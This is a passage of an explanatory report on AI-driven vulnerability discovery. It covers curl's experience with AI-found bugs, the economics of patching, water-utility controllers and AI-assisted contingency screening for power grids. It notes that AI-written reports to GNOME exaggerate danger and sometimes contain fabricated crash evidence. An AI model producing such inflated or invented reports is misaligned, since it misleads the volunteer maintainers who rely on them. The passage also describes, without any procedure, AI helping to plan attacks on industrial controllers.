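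By the usual definition, 40 of the 45 reports (89%) were false positives because they claimed a vulnerability where there was none. But 41 (91%) identified something that could be fixed. Stenberg, who maintains curl, concludes that the reports were of high quality but much too readily described bugs as vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in 2026. Part of the difference arises because curl has raised its threshold for counting a flaw as even a low-severity vulnerability.

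This result is consistent with the 94.2% confirmation rate. The outside firms give priority to the most serious candidates, whereas curl received everything, and the scanner itself rated nearly all of it minor. In addition, the firms mainly check whether a flaw is real, while maintainers also draw on their knowledge of how people use the program and whether an attacker could plausibly reach the faulty code.

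Severity ratings diverge in a similar way. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving the same rating to 88% of the reviewed findings in the November ledger. Anthropic attributes some of the disagreement to project-specific rules that the model doesn't have access to. Projects could narrow the gap by publishing a list of what they don't treat as a vulnerability, so that a scanner can discard such findings before anyone reads them.

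Even accurate reports took a lot of work. Stenberg filed each one separately over several days to avoid overloading the team. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse a long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, the maintainers had still not dealt with 11 of the reported bugs or looked at another 23 that the scanner had labelled as ordinary from the start. Users had never run into most of the problems, and Stenberg may reconsider taking part if future findings are equally trivial.

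### Why companies repair their own code faster

A company that searches its own product for flaws already employs people who know the code. It can assign them to fixing the flaws, test the patches on its own systems and decide when to release them. It doesn't have to convince outsiders that a flaw is real or agree on a publication date with them.

Firefox is open-source, but Mozilla already had an organised process for repairing it before Mythos arrived. Pesoli and colleagues say Mozilla built its AI search on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. The system ran many searches in parallel, removed duplicates and passed the results into Mozilla's normal process for tracking bugs, checking patches and preparing releases.

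Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. They used a model that was already publicly available. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported. The two figures cover different software and perhaps different levels of severity, so they can't be compared precisely. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure.

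When a stranger reports a flaw, a volunteer maintainer has to work out whether the claim is true and whether it matters, then write or review a fix, make sure it breaks nothing, release a new version and often publish a security notice. Several people may report the same flaw in different words. Volunteers were already struggling with AI-generated contributions before Glasswing, as Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described in March.

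### What maintainers ask for

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. Anthropic estimated in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so a large batch can occupy a small team for months. Slower reporting eases the load on volunteer maintainers but leaves more flaws on a private list where nobody is repairing them.

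Shorter reports would help without that drawback. Stenberg finds AI-written reports far too long, even for simple problems, and thinks people still write better ones. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, makes the same complaint about reports to GNOME, a widely used desktop for Linux. Many of them exaggerate the danger, and some include fabricated evidence, such as records of crashes that never happened.

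Catanzaro nevertheless argues against the bans on AI-generated reports that some GNOME maintainers have adopted. Most such reports are now fairly good, and nearly all vulnerability reports are AI-generated, so a ban would shut out almost all of them. Attackers can run the same searches whatever the maintainers decide. Catanzaro also thinks that asking people to rewrite their reports by hand would not work. A scan can find 100 security bugs in one project, and rewriting the reports could take months of unpaid work.

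Others want reports checked before they receive them. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects' code, tried this in a pilot with its owner, Microsoft. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The security team at the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source programs, has done some of this checking itself. People from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, ran Mythos on two of the foundation's projects and sent the results to the team, which analysed them. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes those findings as specific and well reasoned, and good enough that the foundation began its own scans.

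### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheap AI searches for flaws change which part of security work is valuable. For years, the highest published prices were for attackers' tools. In 2024, for example, one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for zero-day attacks on iPhones. Language models have made suspected flaws cheap to produce, but a suspected flaw alone is worth little to a defender. The valuable product is a package containing evidence that the flaw is real and matters, a tested patch, and enough explanation for a maintainer to approve it.

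They express the cost of one accepted fix as a simple formula:

cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

Here *N* is the number of candidate reports and *s* is the share that are real vulnerabilities. *G* is the cost of generating all the candidates, *V* the cost of checking them, *R* the cost of preparing the fixes, and *T* the cost of the maintainers' review and release work. Only *G* falls automatically when searching becomes cheaper.

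Suppose a model produces 100 candidate vulnerabilities at $20 each and people's time costs $100 an hour. Checking a candidate takes two hours, preparing a fix takes six, and the maintainer's part takes four. These hours and prices are invented for illustration. The table compares a batch in which half the candidates are real vulnerabilities with one in which 11% are, as at curl.

| Cost | 50 of 100 are real | 11 of 100 are real |
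|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Checking them | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Preparing fixes | $30,000 | $6,600 |
| Review and release | $20,000 | $4,400 |
| Total | $72,000 | $33,000 |
| Per accepted fix | $1,440 | $3,000 |

If generating candidates were free, an accepted fix in the first batch would cost $1,400 instead of $1,440. The share of candidates that are real flaws affects the cost much more, because someone also has to check the false positives. Volunteers are therefore greatly affected by who does the checking. When Anthropic pays a security firm to review a finding, Anthropic bears most of *V*. OSS Scanner moves that cost to the maintainers, who receive reports sooner in return.

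A model can also prepare the fix, which lowers *R*, but someone still has to review it. About 20% of the passing patches from the best system in Team Atlanta's tests were wrong, and curl's backwards report shows what could happen if a maintainer merged such a change without reading it carefully. Catanzaro notes that reviewing a proposed fix is unwelcome work for people who already have too much to do. A patch is ready to merge only if the maintainer has good reason to trust whoever checked it.

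Money for that kind of checking is harder to find than money for searching. Most of Anthropic's original commitment was credits for using its models, and its later Defender Advantage Fund offers another $35 million in credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for more scans, draft patches and automated tests, but not for volunteers' time. Anthropic has also supported joint efforts to fix flaws. GitHub and Microsoft's pilot is a promising model for relieving maintainers of the checking, but it covered six projects, while Anthropic had sent reports to 680 by November.

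## Water utilities and other operators with few security staff

Most users of open-source software can install a patch by updating and restarting a program, but a water utility often can't patch its systems so easily. Its pumps and valves depend on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, and changing these can interrupt the water supply. AI has made it easy to find flaws in such equipment, but many of the repairs will come late or not at all.

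### A small utility and its controllers

The United States has about 148,000 water systems, of which roughly 53,000 serve the same population all year. Corman (2026), who works on public safety at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told a US House committee in *Research-Driven Resilience* that most are independent and rely on their own equipment. Regulators tightly control what utilities charge, which makes new technology hard to pay for, and much of the infrastructure is decades old.

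A typical controller is a small, rugged computer that repeats one cycle many times a second. It reads sensors, compares the readings with set limits and switches equipment on or off. At a water tower, it might start the pump when the level falls below 60% and stop it at 90%. Many of these systems lack basic security features because engineers designed them before anyone expected to run them over the internet. Utilities connected them later, partly to save money. Some newer systems don't work without an internet connection.

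Updating a controller usually means stopping it. If a full tower holds 400,000 litres and the town uses 50,000 litres an hour, the water lasts eight hours with the pump off, which leaves ample time for a two-hour update. But if the controller fails to restart, someone has to run the pump by hand until the vendor, or the contractor who programmed the controller, can visit. A utility without a spare controller also has nowhere to test the update first. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI and critical infrastructure for the Australian science agency CSIRO. They list continuous operation, short testing windows and old equipment among the constraints that security research tends to overlook.

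The patch also has to reach the utility. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library. Operators of ordinary web servers could fix it quickly, but users of industrial equipment had to wait for each manufacturer to adopt the corrected code, rebuild the device's built-in software and test it. According to Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the wait lasted weeks, and no fix came where the manufacturer had gone out of business. Those users could remove the flaw only by replacing the hardware.

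Few people are available to do this work. Corman reports that 57% of water operators expect to retire within ten years, and that only about 420 of the 53,000 community systems belong to the sector's centre for sharing information about threats. Some utilities would struggle to list what needs patching. A journalist interviewed by Scientific American said utilities often don't know which devices are on their networks.

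### AI finds 99 flaws in device software

In November 2026 the security company Forescout published a study of ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets this kind of equipment communicate over a network. Many manufacturers build the same stack into their products, so one flaw can affect industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment at once.

*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that combined Anthropic's Claude models with existing security tools. Code scanners first applied 32 rules that the researchers had based on their earlier investigations and refined by hand. One kind of rule looked for code that copies more data than a block of memory can hold. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit each suspicious piece of code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the fault,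 and researchers could step in to guide it.

The search produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, about one in three. Sixty-six were new, and the researchers rated 52% of these high or critical in severity.

Model fees came to between $1,200 and $2,300, or about $12 to $23 for each confirmed flaw. *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) gives a lower figure of $2.58 per finding, which appears to cover only the $935 code inspection and to count all 362 initial findings. Searching compiled software without its source code cost about six times as much as searching source code and took twice as long. That is still cheap enough to be useful for industrial equipment, much of which runs proprietary code.

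The search took 90 hours, including 80 hours of validation. Forescout compares this with about nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project, as does Geller (2026) in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the 90 hours exclude the work of building the system and the earlier project covered 14 stacks, including seven of these ten. The new search also benefited from what the researchers learned in the earlier project.

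The system was also less thorough, rediscovering only 40% of the flaws already known in the ten stacks. Known flaws help measure how much a search misses, as planted flaws did in DARPA's contest. The 40% figure may overstate the system's thoroughness, because the scanning rules drew on records of earlier investigations. A quick search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe.

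Sugue reports that Forescout notified vendors and maintainers of 54 of the new flaws, but doesn't say how many have been repaired. One large manufacturer has found that some of its building controllers are affected, and others are still investigating. These are early steps, because a fix has to pass from the stack's developer to the device maker and then to the operator.

Forescout's report on an earlier project, *Project Memoria Lookback Report*, describes vendors that patched flaws without telling anyone. Other companies using the same code didn't know they needed the patch, and millions of devices stayed vulnerable for a long time. Old flaws with available patches remain by far the biggest risk to connected devices, according to research covered by Geller (2026) in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*. The 66 new flaws add to a backlog that operators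 were already failing to clear.

### Why weak security used to be enough

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organisations that rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. They contrast these with companies such as Google, which spend heavily on defence and can adopt new methods quickly. Murphy and Stone think many organisations won't invest more in defence as the threat grows, or won't do so in time. Most people debating whether AI favours attackers or defenders assume that defenders will.

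Murphy and Stone argue that organisations with few security staff have mostly escaped serious harm because attacking them wasn't profitable. AI lowers the cost of an attack, so more of them become worth attacking, and they can't repair their systems quickly enough to keep up. Murphy and Stone therefore expect a surge in damage before defences improve.

The economic part of the argument can be written as a condition. An attack pays when

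*p* × *G* > *C* + *L*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *C* the cost of the attack and *L* the expected cost of being caught. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of extracting $50,000 from a small firm, an expected gain of $5,000. If the attack takes 100 hours of skilled work at $80 an hour, it costs $8,000 and isn't worth trying. If AI reduces the work to 20 hours, the cost falls to $1,600 and the attack pays, provided that *L* is below $3,400. The firm's defences haven't changed.

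#### Did poor returns keep attackers away?

Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. They infer that many more firms are vulnerable than attackers have had time to exploit. Skilled attackers are scarce, partly because people with the same skills can earn good money in legal jobs and some fear arrest.

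The survey shows that defences are weak, but it can't show why attackers stayed away. Another possibility is that criminals hold back to avoid provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that such restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't reliably predict the damage they will cause. The group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause the widespread disruption that followed.

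Poor returns explain how criminals treat water utilities better than they explain how states do. Corman notes that water has largely avoided the ransomware that has ravaged health care, which is consistent with criminals seeing little profit in it. But Chinese military hackers have broken into US water facilities, and Corman believes they want the ability to cause panic or hinder the armed forces in a crisis. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) quotes an unnamed security expert who called that summer's intrusions opportunistic but "almost certainly a result of the war". Officials suspect Iranian involvement in them. Attackers like these seek disruption, so a small town's inability to pay a ransom does not protect it from them.

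#### Does AI make these attacks cheaper?

Murphy and Stone expect AI to take over parts of an attack that once needed constant human attention, and to guide people without technical training. It may also remove clues that investigators use to identify attackers, which would lower *L* as well as *C*. Before their paper appeared in August 2025, one of them had used an older Claude model to exploit several serious, already published flaws within hours. Models have improved greatly since then.

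Forescout's low costs support the claim, at least for finding flaws. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could also help plan attacks on controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

After finding a flaw, an attacker who wants to harm a water supply may also need to understand the particular plant, and its operators can intervene. According to Corman, most publicly known incidents that reached control equipment ended before they did significant harm, or staff dealt with them by hand. Forescout's own head of research says the work still needed experts. The evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes physical damage easier to cause.

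#### Can these organisations repair in time?

Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, a US credit reporting agency. In March 2017, the maintainers of a program that Equifax used announced a critical flaw. The company began patching at once and thought it had finished within days, but it had overlooked an application on an old part of its network. Attackers broke in on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until 30 July. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching, but the company had put off both.

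The argument is best supported for operators with few security staff. Equifax had a security executive and a staffed IT department, yet it failed to patch a known flaw in a web application. A utility with neither will probably do worse, and its controllers are harder to patch.

Murphy and Stone think an AI tool that continuously lists devices and software would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. It could also identify flaws that don't matter because the organisation never uses the affected feature. But every organisation's network is different, so somebody has to fit the tool to each one and pay to keep it running. Small utilities would get the most from the inventory, because they often have no reliable list to begin with.

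Murphy and Stone argue against waiting to improve security, because a wave of attacks would leave many organisations competing for the same few specialists, and modernising old systems can take years. Waiting could still seem rational to a utility if a breach may cost it less than prevention, but much of the damage falls on others, such as a hospital that loses its water.

### What hosted services and automatic updates can protect

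Hosted services and automatic updates are the best answer to the claim that small organisations can't repair flaws quickly. A utility that rents its email and billing systems from a large provider gets the provider's patches without doing anything. Murphy and Stone accept that improvements at leading companies benefit their customers in this way, but warn that a supplier with poor security can leave even a careful customer exposed.

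For water utilities, this protection covers the systems that attackers have hit most often. Corman reports that nearly all cyber incidents at utilities have affected business systems such as billing. Moving these systems to a competent provider could prevent many of these incidents, but the provider could become a single point of failure.

Automatic updates are a sensible default for a utility's office computers, but they are risky for the controllers that run its pumps. An update that restarted a controller at the wrong moment, or changed how it read a sensor, could cause the interruption it was meant to prevent. A controller also can't depend entirely on a distant server, because the pump has to keep working when the internet connection fails.

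### Disconnecting, simplifying and rehearsing

Some security specialists have concluded that many operators should put less effort into patching and make their equipment harder to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology has gathered volunteers to work on this approach in a 100-day project running from 3 September to 10 December 2026. The institute's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) sets out the plan. The institute will publish the findings and tools after the project ends. As of 5 December, the project's ideas were still proposals under study.

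One of those ideas is "if you can't protect it, disconnect it". Disconnecting a device leaves its flaws in place but removes the easiest route to them, including flaws that nobody has found yet. It also works when the manufacturer no longer exists. For devices that no longer receive patches, Forescout similarly recommends isolation in a tightly controlled part of the network. Its chief executive argues that containing risk should take priority over patching. Forescout sells products for that purpose, but the advice makes sense for a controller that will never get another update.

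A utility that disconnects its pumps from outside networks may have to send people to sites that one person could previously watch from a single place, and vendors can no longer diagnose faults remotely. A partial solution is to let readings out of the control network while blocking commands from outside. Even a fully disconnected controller is still at risk if a contractor plugs an infected laptop into it.

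The institute also wants operators to consider removing complexity and adding engineering safeguards. For example, a mechanical valve that closes when a tank is full will prevent an overflow whatever the controller does. It protects against software bugs and operator mistakes as well as attacks, and a water engineer can maintain it without training in computer security.

Its third proposal is a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff run the service by hand. The drill tests people as well as equipment, and can reveal that a valve has seized, that only one employee knows how to start the backup pump, or that the emergency phone numbers are stored on a server that staff can't reach.

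Some evidence suggests that manual operation works: the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, switched to it after an attack in 2023. But Corman warns that some newer systems may have no manual option, and many of the people who know how to work without the automation are due to retire. Running one plant by hand for a day is also weak evidence that utilities could run many plants by hand for weeks, when neighbouring utilities can't lend staff.

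Operators have limited time, so they need to know where to start. One of the sprint's five working groups is ranking essential services by how much harm their loss would do and mapping how they depend on each other. Corman's project, UnDisruptable27, has already chosen to start with water systems that supply hospitals. It looked for services whose loss would contribute to deaths or panic within 24 to 48 hours, and found that water was less prepared than energy or health care. In May 2026 the project was midway through a pilot.

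Another group is assessing more drastic remedies, including their risk to bystanders. The institute cites BrickerBot, a program that disabled insecure devices it could reach over the internet. Its creator had not considered that many medical devices ran the same software.

AI has a small part in these plans. The institute thinks operators with so few resources are unlikely to use AI-powered defences, and asks instead how advanced models could help their suppliers. This is sensible because a manufacturer can fix a flaw once for thousands of customers. Corman complained in May that the initial group in Project Glasswing included no maker of industrial control systems. Anthropic added water organisations in a June expansion, but a utility usually can't write patches for the controllers it buys.

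### Help from volunteers and government

The longest-running volunteer scheme is DEF CON Franklin, organised by people from the DEF CON hacker conference. About 350 people signed up after its launch in 2024. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, writes that it helped five utilities in four states in its first nine months. The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector* lists the states as Indiana, Oregon, Utah and Vermont. Volunteers helped utilities identify the devices on their networks and require more than a password to log in.

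These repairs are useful, and the utilities pay no fees for them. But at a rate of five utilities every nine months, reaching all 53,000 community systems would take nearly 8,000 years. Franklin had 70 volunteers for each utility it helped, so a shortage of volunteers was not the limiting factor. Jake Braun, one of its founders, told Cybersecurity Dive that the difficulty is delivering help on a large scale.

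Franklin launched the Water Watch Center with the National Rural Water Association on 7 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) describes it as a managed security service for utilities that have no security staff. Monitoring software on a utility's network looks for attacks and vulnerabilities, and the vendor reports any findings to the utility. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. The centre can reach many small operators through the association, whose state branches have more than 31,000 member systems, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *First water utilities take volunteer cyber help*.

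Monitoring is easier to expand than visits because one vendor can watch many networks, but repair still depends on someone who can act on the reports. If the centre enrols thousands of utilities, its volunteers could face a backlog like that of the open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing.

The US government began its own pilot, Project Watershed 250, in Texas on 31 August. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that the project offers free security and AI tools to utilities with few resources and connects them with companies including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare. The White House's cyber office runs the pilot with Texas Cyber Command, a state agency. It will stress-test utilities over six months and could become a national model, according to Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026).

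| Programme | Main form of help | Who makes the repair | Results by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON Franklin | Volunteers work with a utility on basic security | Volunteers and utility staff | Five utilities helped in the first nine months |
| Water Watch Center | Continuous monitoring and reports | Utility staff, or a volunteer on request | No repair figures yet |
| Project Watershed 250 | Free tools and company expertise | Utilities, with help from companies | Pilot still running |
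| UnDisruptable27 | Engineering changes at water systems that supply hospitals | Utilities and hospitals, with the project's help | Midway through its pilot in May |

Only Franklin's first pilot has a completed result, and it measures utilities helped rather than attacks prevented. Government has more money and can bring in large companies, while the volunteers have more experience working inside small utilities. Neither has yet shown that it can replace old controllers, which takes money as well as advice.

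Watershed 250 should finish around the end of February 2027. Its purpose, as quoted in CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*, is to "find out what works". To do that, the organisers would need to count the weaknesses that utilities repaired or isolated, and check some months later whether those repairs had lasted. The number of utilities that accepted free software would be a much weaker measure.

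## Electricity grids: searching for failures that spread

When one part of a power grid fails, the load on other parts changes immediately. A weak point may therefore be a combination of parts, even if the grid could lose any one of them without harm. Engineers have long calculated what happens when a grid loses any single part. There are too many combinations to check this way, so researchers are using AI to pick out the ones worth calculating in full.

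### How one lost line overloads another

Electricity flows along every route between a power station and its customers at once, and routes that impede the current less carry more of it. When a line fails, its share moves to the remaining routes almost instantly. If this pushes another line above its rating, that line heats up and sags, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its load then moves to other lines, which may also overload, causing a cascade of failures.

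In a hypothetical grid with four nodes, a main power station supplies a city that uses 100 megawatts (MW) and a town that uses 50 MW. A backup station near the city can produce 80 MW but is normally idle. Five lines connect the nodes. Each can carry up to 90 MW, and all impede the current equally.

| Line | Route | Normal load | Load after line 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main station to city | 50 MW | Out of service |
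| 2 | Main station to city | 50 MW | 83.3 MW |
| 3 | Main station to town | 50 MW | 66.7 MW |
| 4 | Town to city | 0 MW | 16.7 MW |
| 5 | Backup station to city | 0 MW | 0 MW |

When line 1 fails, its 50 MW can reach the city along line 2 or through the town. The route through the town uses two lines, so it impedes the current twice as much as line 2 does and takes half as much of the extra power. No line then carries more than 90 MW. The grid also withstands the loss of any other single line, so it satisfies the N-1 rule, the main standard operators use to run real grids.

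*Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (Rahman and Kekatos, 2026) describes a grid with *N* components as N-k secure when it keeps working after any plausible loss of *k* important parts (lines, transformers or generators). In the strict version, the grid must stay within its limits without any adjustment. A looser version lets operators respond, provided they have a plan for each failure and enough time to carry it out.

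The invented grid fails the strict test for two losses. If lines 1 and 2 both fail, line 3 has to carry all 150 MW. It disconnects, and the city and the town lose power. To simulate larger cascades, researchers remove the overloaded lines, recalculate the flows, and repeat until nothing more disconnects, as in *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026). The result is the amount of demand the grid can no longer serve.

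### Why nobody checks every combination

A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million possible pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2) and 167 billion triples. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) describes a conventional solver that takes about 6.8 milliseconds of processor time to check the loss of one line on a test grid with 9,241 nodes, compared with 97 milliseconds for a commonly used tool. If checking a combination takes as long as checking a single loss, the faster solver could check every pair in about four days on one processor, but checking every triple would take 36 years.

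A thousand processors would cut the 36 years to 13 days, but the results would apply to only one set of operating conditions, and demand, sunshine and wind all change within the hour. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* that a combination of failures that is harmless when demand is low can be critical when the grid is under stress.

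### Finding the worst case after the best response

Simply counting the demand lost in a cascade would exaggerate the danger of some combinations, because operators can start generators or disconnect a few customers to save the rest. The worst-case search therefore has two levels:

maximum over *S* of [ minimum over *r* of *U*(*S*, *r*) ]

Here *S* is a set of *k* lost components, *r* is a possible response by the operator, and *U* is the demand left unserved. The inner level finds the response that leaves the least demand unserved after a given set of losses. The outer level finds the set of losses that leaves the most demand unserved even after that response. An attacker who knew the grid well would be solving the outer problem, and could use flaws in control devices to cause several losses at once.

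The invented grid has ten pairs of lines.

| Lines lost | Unserved demand with no response | Unserved demand after the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 150 MW | 0 MW |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 150 MW | 0 MW |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 4 | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| 3 and 4 | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Any pair that includes line 5 | 0 MW | 0 MW |

If lines 1 and 2 fail, the operator can start the backup station and run it at 60 MW. The main station then sends 90 MW to the town, which uses 50 MW and passes 40 MW on to the city. Losing lines 3 and 4 cuts off the town, and no response can help. This pair is the worst when the operator can respond, although it does the least damage of the six harmful pairs when nobody responds. Line 4 normally carries no power, so a planner who looked only at the busiest lines would miss this pair.

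The zeros in the last column are accurate only if the backup station starts before an overloaded line disconnects. If the station takes ten minutes to start and the line disconnects after five, the middle column is accurate instead. A search should therefore include response times.

*Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (Sundar, Mastin and colleagues, 2024) solves a version of this problem in which some components may already be out of service, such as after a storm. It compares two methods on a standard test grid. The first replaces the inner minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, so standard optimisation software can solve both levels together. The second is a faster approximation that is exact only under certain assumptions.

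### Using a learned model to make a shortlist

A full power-flow calculation starts by guessing the voltage at every node, then corrects the guesses until the power entering and leaving each node balances. Engineers often use a much faster simplification called the DC approximation, which ignores differences in voltage level. A third option is to train a neural network on thousands of solved cases, which then estimates the state of the grid in a single pass.

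Mai and colleagues use such models to choose which combinations to check. They train one neural network on the intact grid and on single losses, and use it to score random combinations. They then run exact calculations on the highest-scoring combinations and train a second network on the results. This second network, a diffusion model of the type often used to generate images, proposes combinations likely to be severe under current conditions. The researchers check each proposal with an exact calculation. On a 118-node grid, the 200 proposed combinations had an average severity of about 310 on the researchers' index, compared with 130 for random ones.

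Other researchers try to speed up the calculation itself. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, present a model that estimates voltages and flows and repeatedly corrects its own errors. Rahman and Kekatos train a model only on the intact grid. To represent a lost line, they leave the line in place and adjust the power entering at its two ends until the result matches a grid without it. They therefore don't have to train a separate model for every possible loss.

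*Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (Alizadeh, Zeynali and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of finding the cheapest generation schedule that can survive any single line loss. Its model predicts which losses affect the schedule, so the planner can leave out the others.

| Work | Test grid and losses | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
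| Mai and colleagues | 39 nodes, six losses at once | Half a second, compared with 197 minutes for every combination | Number of missed cases not measured |
| Puech and colleagues | 2,000 and 10,000 nodes for speed; 2,000 nodes and up to 20 losses for accuracy | 28 to 29 times as fast as the exact calculation | With ten losses, power balanced to within 1% at 84% of nodes (69% for the DC approximation) |
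| Rahman and Kekatos | 6,717 nodes, single line losses | Faster than the exact calculation, slower than the DC approximation | Mean squared voltage error below 0.3% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 60 nodes, single line losses | 1.5 seconds instead of 6.3 with an ideal shortlist | No relevant loss missed; the model kept about 22 of 41 |

Mai and colleagues' method is more than 20,000 times as fast as a complete search mainly because it checks 200 combinations instead of millions. Puech and colleagues' speeds come from the smallest version of their model, but the accuracy figure comes from the largest. They made an unusually fair comparison by letting the conventional solver use many processor cores, and found that their model had little or no speed advantage on grids of up to 500 nodes. Better conventional software can also bring large gains. The fast solver described above uses no machine learning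 and was 14 to 18 times as fast as the common tool.

#### The cases a shortlist leaves out

The exact check at the end is a power-flow calculation, which can reject a false positive in milliseconds. In software, an expert may need hours to reject a false report. The serious risk is that a dangerous combination never reaches the shortlist, because no later step can recover it.

Mai and colleagues offer a way to control that risk. If a share *p* of the model's proposals are severe, the chance that *B* independent proposals include no severe case is (1 − *p*)^*B*. If *p* is 5%, 59 proposals are enough to bring that chance below 5%. The list would then probably contain at least one severe case, but it could still omit the worst one, or most of them. Their severity rankings also leave out the proposals for which the exact calculation found no solution, about 13% of the total, even though a missing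 solution can mean that the grid would collapse.

Average accuracy reveals little about how a model handles severe failures. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports typical voltage errors below 0.5% on most of its test grids after two lines fail at random, but most random failures are mild. In the data that Puech and colleagues used to study stressed grids, only 0.0071% of lines and transformers were overloaded, which gives a model very few examples of the overloads that the search is meant to find. On a separate benchmark, their model's average errors were small, but its largest errors were often several times the average power at a node.

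*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026), an independent study, found similar problems when it tested three publicly released models, including GENCO, on conditions outside their training data. All three became less accurate as demand rose beyond the range they were trained on. One continued to produce answers when demand was 10% above the highest level at which a valid solution existed. A conventional solver would fail to converge, which would alert the engineer, but these models give no warning.

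Researchers could measure missed cases directly. The 118-node test grid has 186 lines and transformers, which make 17,205 pairs, and a conventional solver can check them all within minutes. Like the planted flaws in DARPA's contest, the complete list of severe pairs would show what share a learned model finds. *Data-Optimized Contingency Screening* (Salako, Osikomaiya and Olamiju, 2026) comes close to this by classifying losses of one to three components on grids with 14 and 30 nodes. Its best classifier scored 0.86 and 0.97 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect. Good results on grids this small may not carry over to large ones. Operators keep detailed maps of real grids secret, so most researchers have to work with public test grids.

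### The Iberian blackout as a test

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report* attributes the blackout to several interacting factors and describes it as the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. The chair of ENTSO-E's board had said earlier that nothing pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

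Voltage has to stay within a set range, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy.

That morning, power and voltage had been swinging across the grid. Operators damped the swings, but their measures also reduced the load on the lines, so voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer disconnected, removing 355 MW of generation. Two further disconnections, 19 and 20 seconds later, removed another 1,655 MW. The lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21 the grid had separated from France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the rest of the grid, but that could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage.

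ENTSO-E describes several weaknesses in voltage control:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected.
- Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.
- Some conventional generators provided less voltage control than the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it.
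- Operators switched shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

#### Would a worst-case search have found it?

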